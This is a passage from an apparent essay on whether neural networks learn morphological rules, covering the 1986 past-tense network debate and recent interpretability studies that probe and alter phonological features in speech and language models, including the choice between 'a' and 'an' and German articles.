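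Some models could also have fitted almost any result. The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit is weak support for a theory unless we know which results the theory could not have fitted. Pinker and Prince had already raised this objection to the 1986 network's learning curve, which depended on the training schedule. The curve's match with children's learning would have been stronger evidence if the schedule had been based on records of what children hear.

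Testing many versions of a model creates a similar risk. If a network's scores for 58 invented verbs are unrelated to people's ratings, the correlation will still typically differ from zero by about 0.13 through luck. Researchers who test 20 independent versions and report the best can expect a correlation of about 0.25. The correlations for Ma and Gao's versions, which they tested on 58 verbs, ranged from −0.19 to 0.70. The highest is probably not due to luck alone, but it still overstates how well a network of this kind usually does.

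Rule theories can also be too flexible, as the dual-mechanism account became once it allowed that people could store some regular forms. The made-up verb *ploamph* was a better test because the two sides predicted different results. But even when the 1986 network failed on such verbs, its defenders could blame the way it encoded sounds or the verbs it was trained on and keep the general idea.

The psychologist Michael McCloskey went further in *Networks and Theories* (1991), arguing that networks are not theories, or even simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories. His view is understandable, because a theory of the past tense should identify the features of speakers and their language that matter. A trained network has thousands or billions of weights, and we cannot tell from its success which of them matter, or which of its designer's choices were accidental.

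Mark Seidenberg answered this kind of objection in 1993. According to Goldsmith (1998), he borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which organise experimental findings, and explanatory ones. In these terms, critics who want a network to summarise the findings are asking for a descriptive theory.

In their later review, Seidenberg and Plaut give three reasons to build models. A theory stated only in words, such as "a rule plus a memory", can rely on a mechanism that would not work, and running it as a program exposes the flaw. A model may also produce a behaviour in a way nobody had thought of, and its predictions are definite enough to compare with data from children, adults and patients.

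The first two reasons do not require a close match with people. The 1986 network made many errors, but it showed that one mechanism can produce both *walked* and *took*. Large language models are less useful as evidence of this kind because they learn from an enormous quantity of text, while a child learns the past tense from a small fraction of it.

### Reading and changing a model's features

Researchers can study the mechanism in people only indirectly, through reaction times, brain scans and the dissociations that brain damage produces. In a network, they can inspect and change every unit. Reading out a feature with a classifier doesn't show that the network uses it, but altering the feature and checking whether the output changes can. Dankers and colleagues did both in their work on German plurals.

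Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, only read features out of Wav2Vec, a network trained on 960 hours of unlabelled English recordings. The network represents each spoken word as a list of numbers, so researchers can add and subtract words. Subtracting *shirt* from *shirts* and adding *cheese* should give something close to *cheeses* if the network represents the plural consistently. They also trained an extra layer to tell words apart, and ranked about 334,000 spoken words by how close they were to the result of each calculation.

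With the extra layer, the correct noun plural ranked near the top of the list on average, while chance would have put it around position 94,000. The arithmetic also worked between plurals and verbs, so the difference between *daughter* and *daughters* helped to find *owns* from *own*. It even worked for grammatically unrelated pairs such as *though* and *those*. When the researchers offered *bays* and *base* as possible partners for *bay*, the result was nearly always closer to *bays*, which follows the English pattern of adding /z/ after a voiced sound.

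The extra layer therefore seems to represent a pattern of pronunciation that is largely independent of grammar. Pinker and Prince had objected that networks would have to learn the same facts about English sounds separately for plurals, verbs and possessives. Here a single network learned one pattern that covers at least two endings. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether changing the pattern affected how the network recognised words, so the pattern may play no part in that recognition.

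Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, took the second step. They studied the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the first sound of the next word and not on its spelling (*a university*, *an hour*). Language models receive only text, so they have to infer the sound. The researchers used three small open models with between one and three billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026:

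1. They trained a classifier to separate words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound, using the list of numbers that represents each word in the model. They trained it only on words whose spelling agrees with their sound.
2. They tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. It classified all 41 correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third.
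3. They created new words directly as lists of numbers, without any spelling. They varied only how far each word lay along the direction that the classifier had found.
4. They put each new word into a Chinese sentence and asked the model to translate it into English. Chinese does not distinguish *a* from *an*, so the sentence gave no hint.

The formula for a new word is

new word = base − (base · d) d + αd

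where d is the classifier's direction, base · d measures how far the starting word already lies along it, and α is the amount the researchers put back. For example, if d is (1, 0) and the starting word is (0.3, 0.8), removing the first part leaves (0, 0.8), and an α of 1 gives (1, 0.8). As α increased, all three models switched from *a* to *an*.

A model writing English must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Kim and Lee found that the model's state at that point already predicted the noun. In the later layers, the right noun was among the top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. Changing the sound feature of the predicted noun reversed the choice of article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the most effective layer. They found similar effects of the sound feature on word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

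This is closer to a rule than to a list of memorised phrases, because one feature shared by thousands of words controls the choice, even for a word the model has never seen. Kim and Lee describe only the behaviour as rule-like, and do not claim that the model applies a symbolic rule. The models preferred *a* before consonants more strongly than *an* before vowels, probably because *a* is more common, whereas a rule would apply equally in both cases. The new words were also statistically similar to real ones, so the experiment did not test unusual-sounding words like *ploamph*. And the choice between *a* and *an* has no irregular cases, so it can't show whether a model handles rules and exceptions differently.

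When Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether a new word began with a vowel sound, changing the feature had only weak and inconsistent effects. A model's answers about words can therefore differ from how it uses them. This may matter for Hofmann's comparison, because the researchers prompted GPT-4 for its preferred noun but measured GPT-J's probabilities.

The results of a study of German articles look less like a rule. The German word for "the" depends on the noun's gender and its case, or role in the sentence, and the same form can serve several combinations. *Der*, for example, is used for both masculine subjects and feminine indirect objects. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing*, calculated how the weights of six language models would have to change to replace one article with another in one combination of gender and case. When they made such changes,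 articles often shifted in unrelated combinations too, and different changes affected many of the same neurons. Drechsel and colleagues argue that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations instead of strict rules. The overlap is ambiguous evidence, however, because a model that represented gender once and used it in every grammatical case would also share neurons between combinations.

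In a similar experiment on the past tense, researchers would look for a feature that marks a verb as regular, change it in a verb such as *sing*, and see whether the model wrote *singed*. They would also test whether the feature worked as well for *ploamph* as for *rick*. If it did, the network would contain something that stands for "any verb", and Pinker and Prince could say that the network implements their rule. If the effect weakened as verbs became stranger, that would suggest the ending depends on resemblance to known verbs. Neither result would establish how people form the past tense, but each would suggest a specific prediction to test on people.
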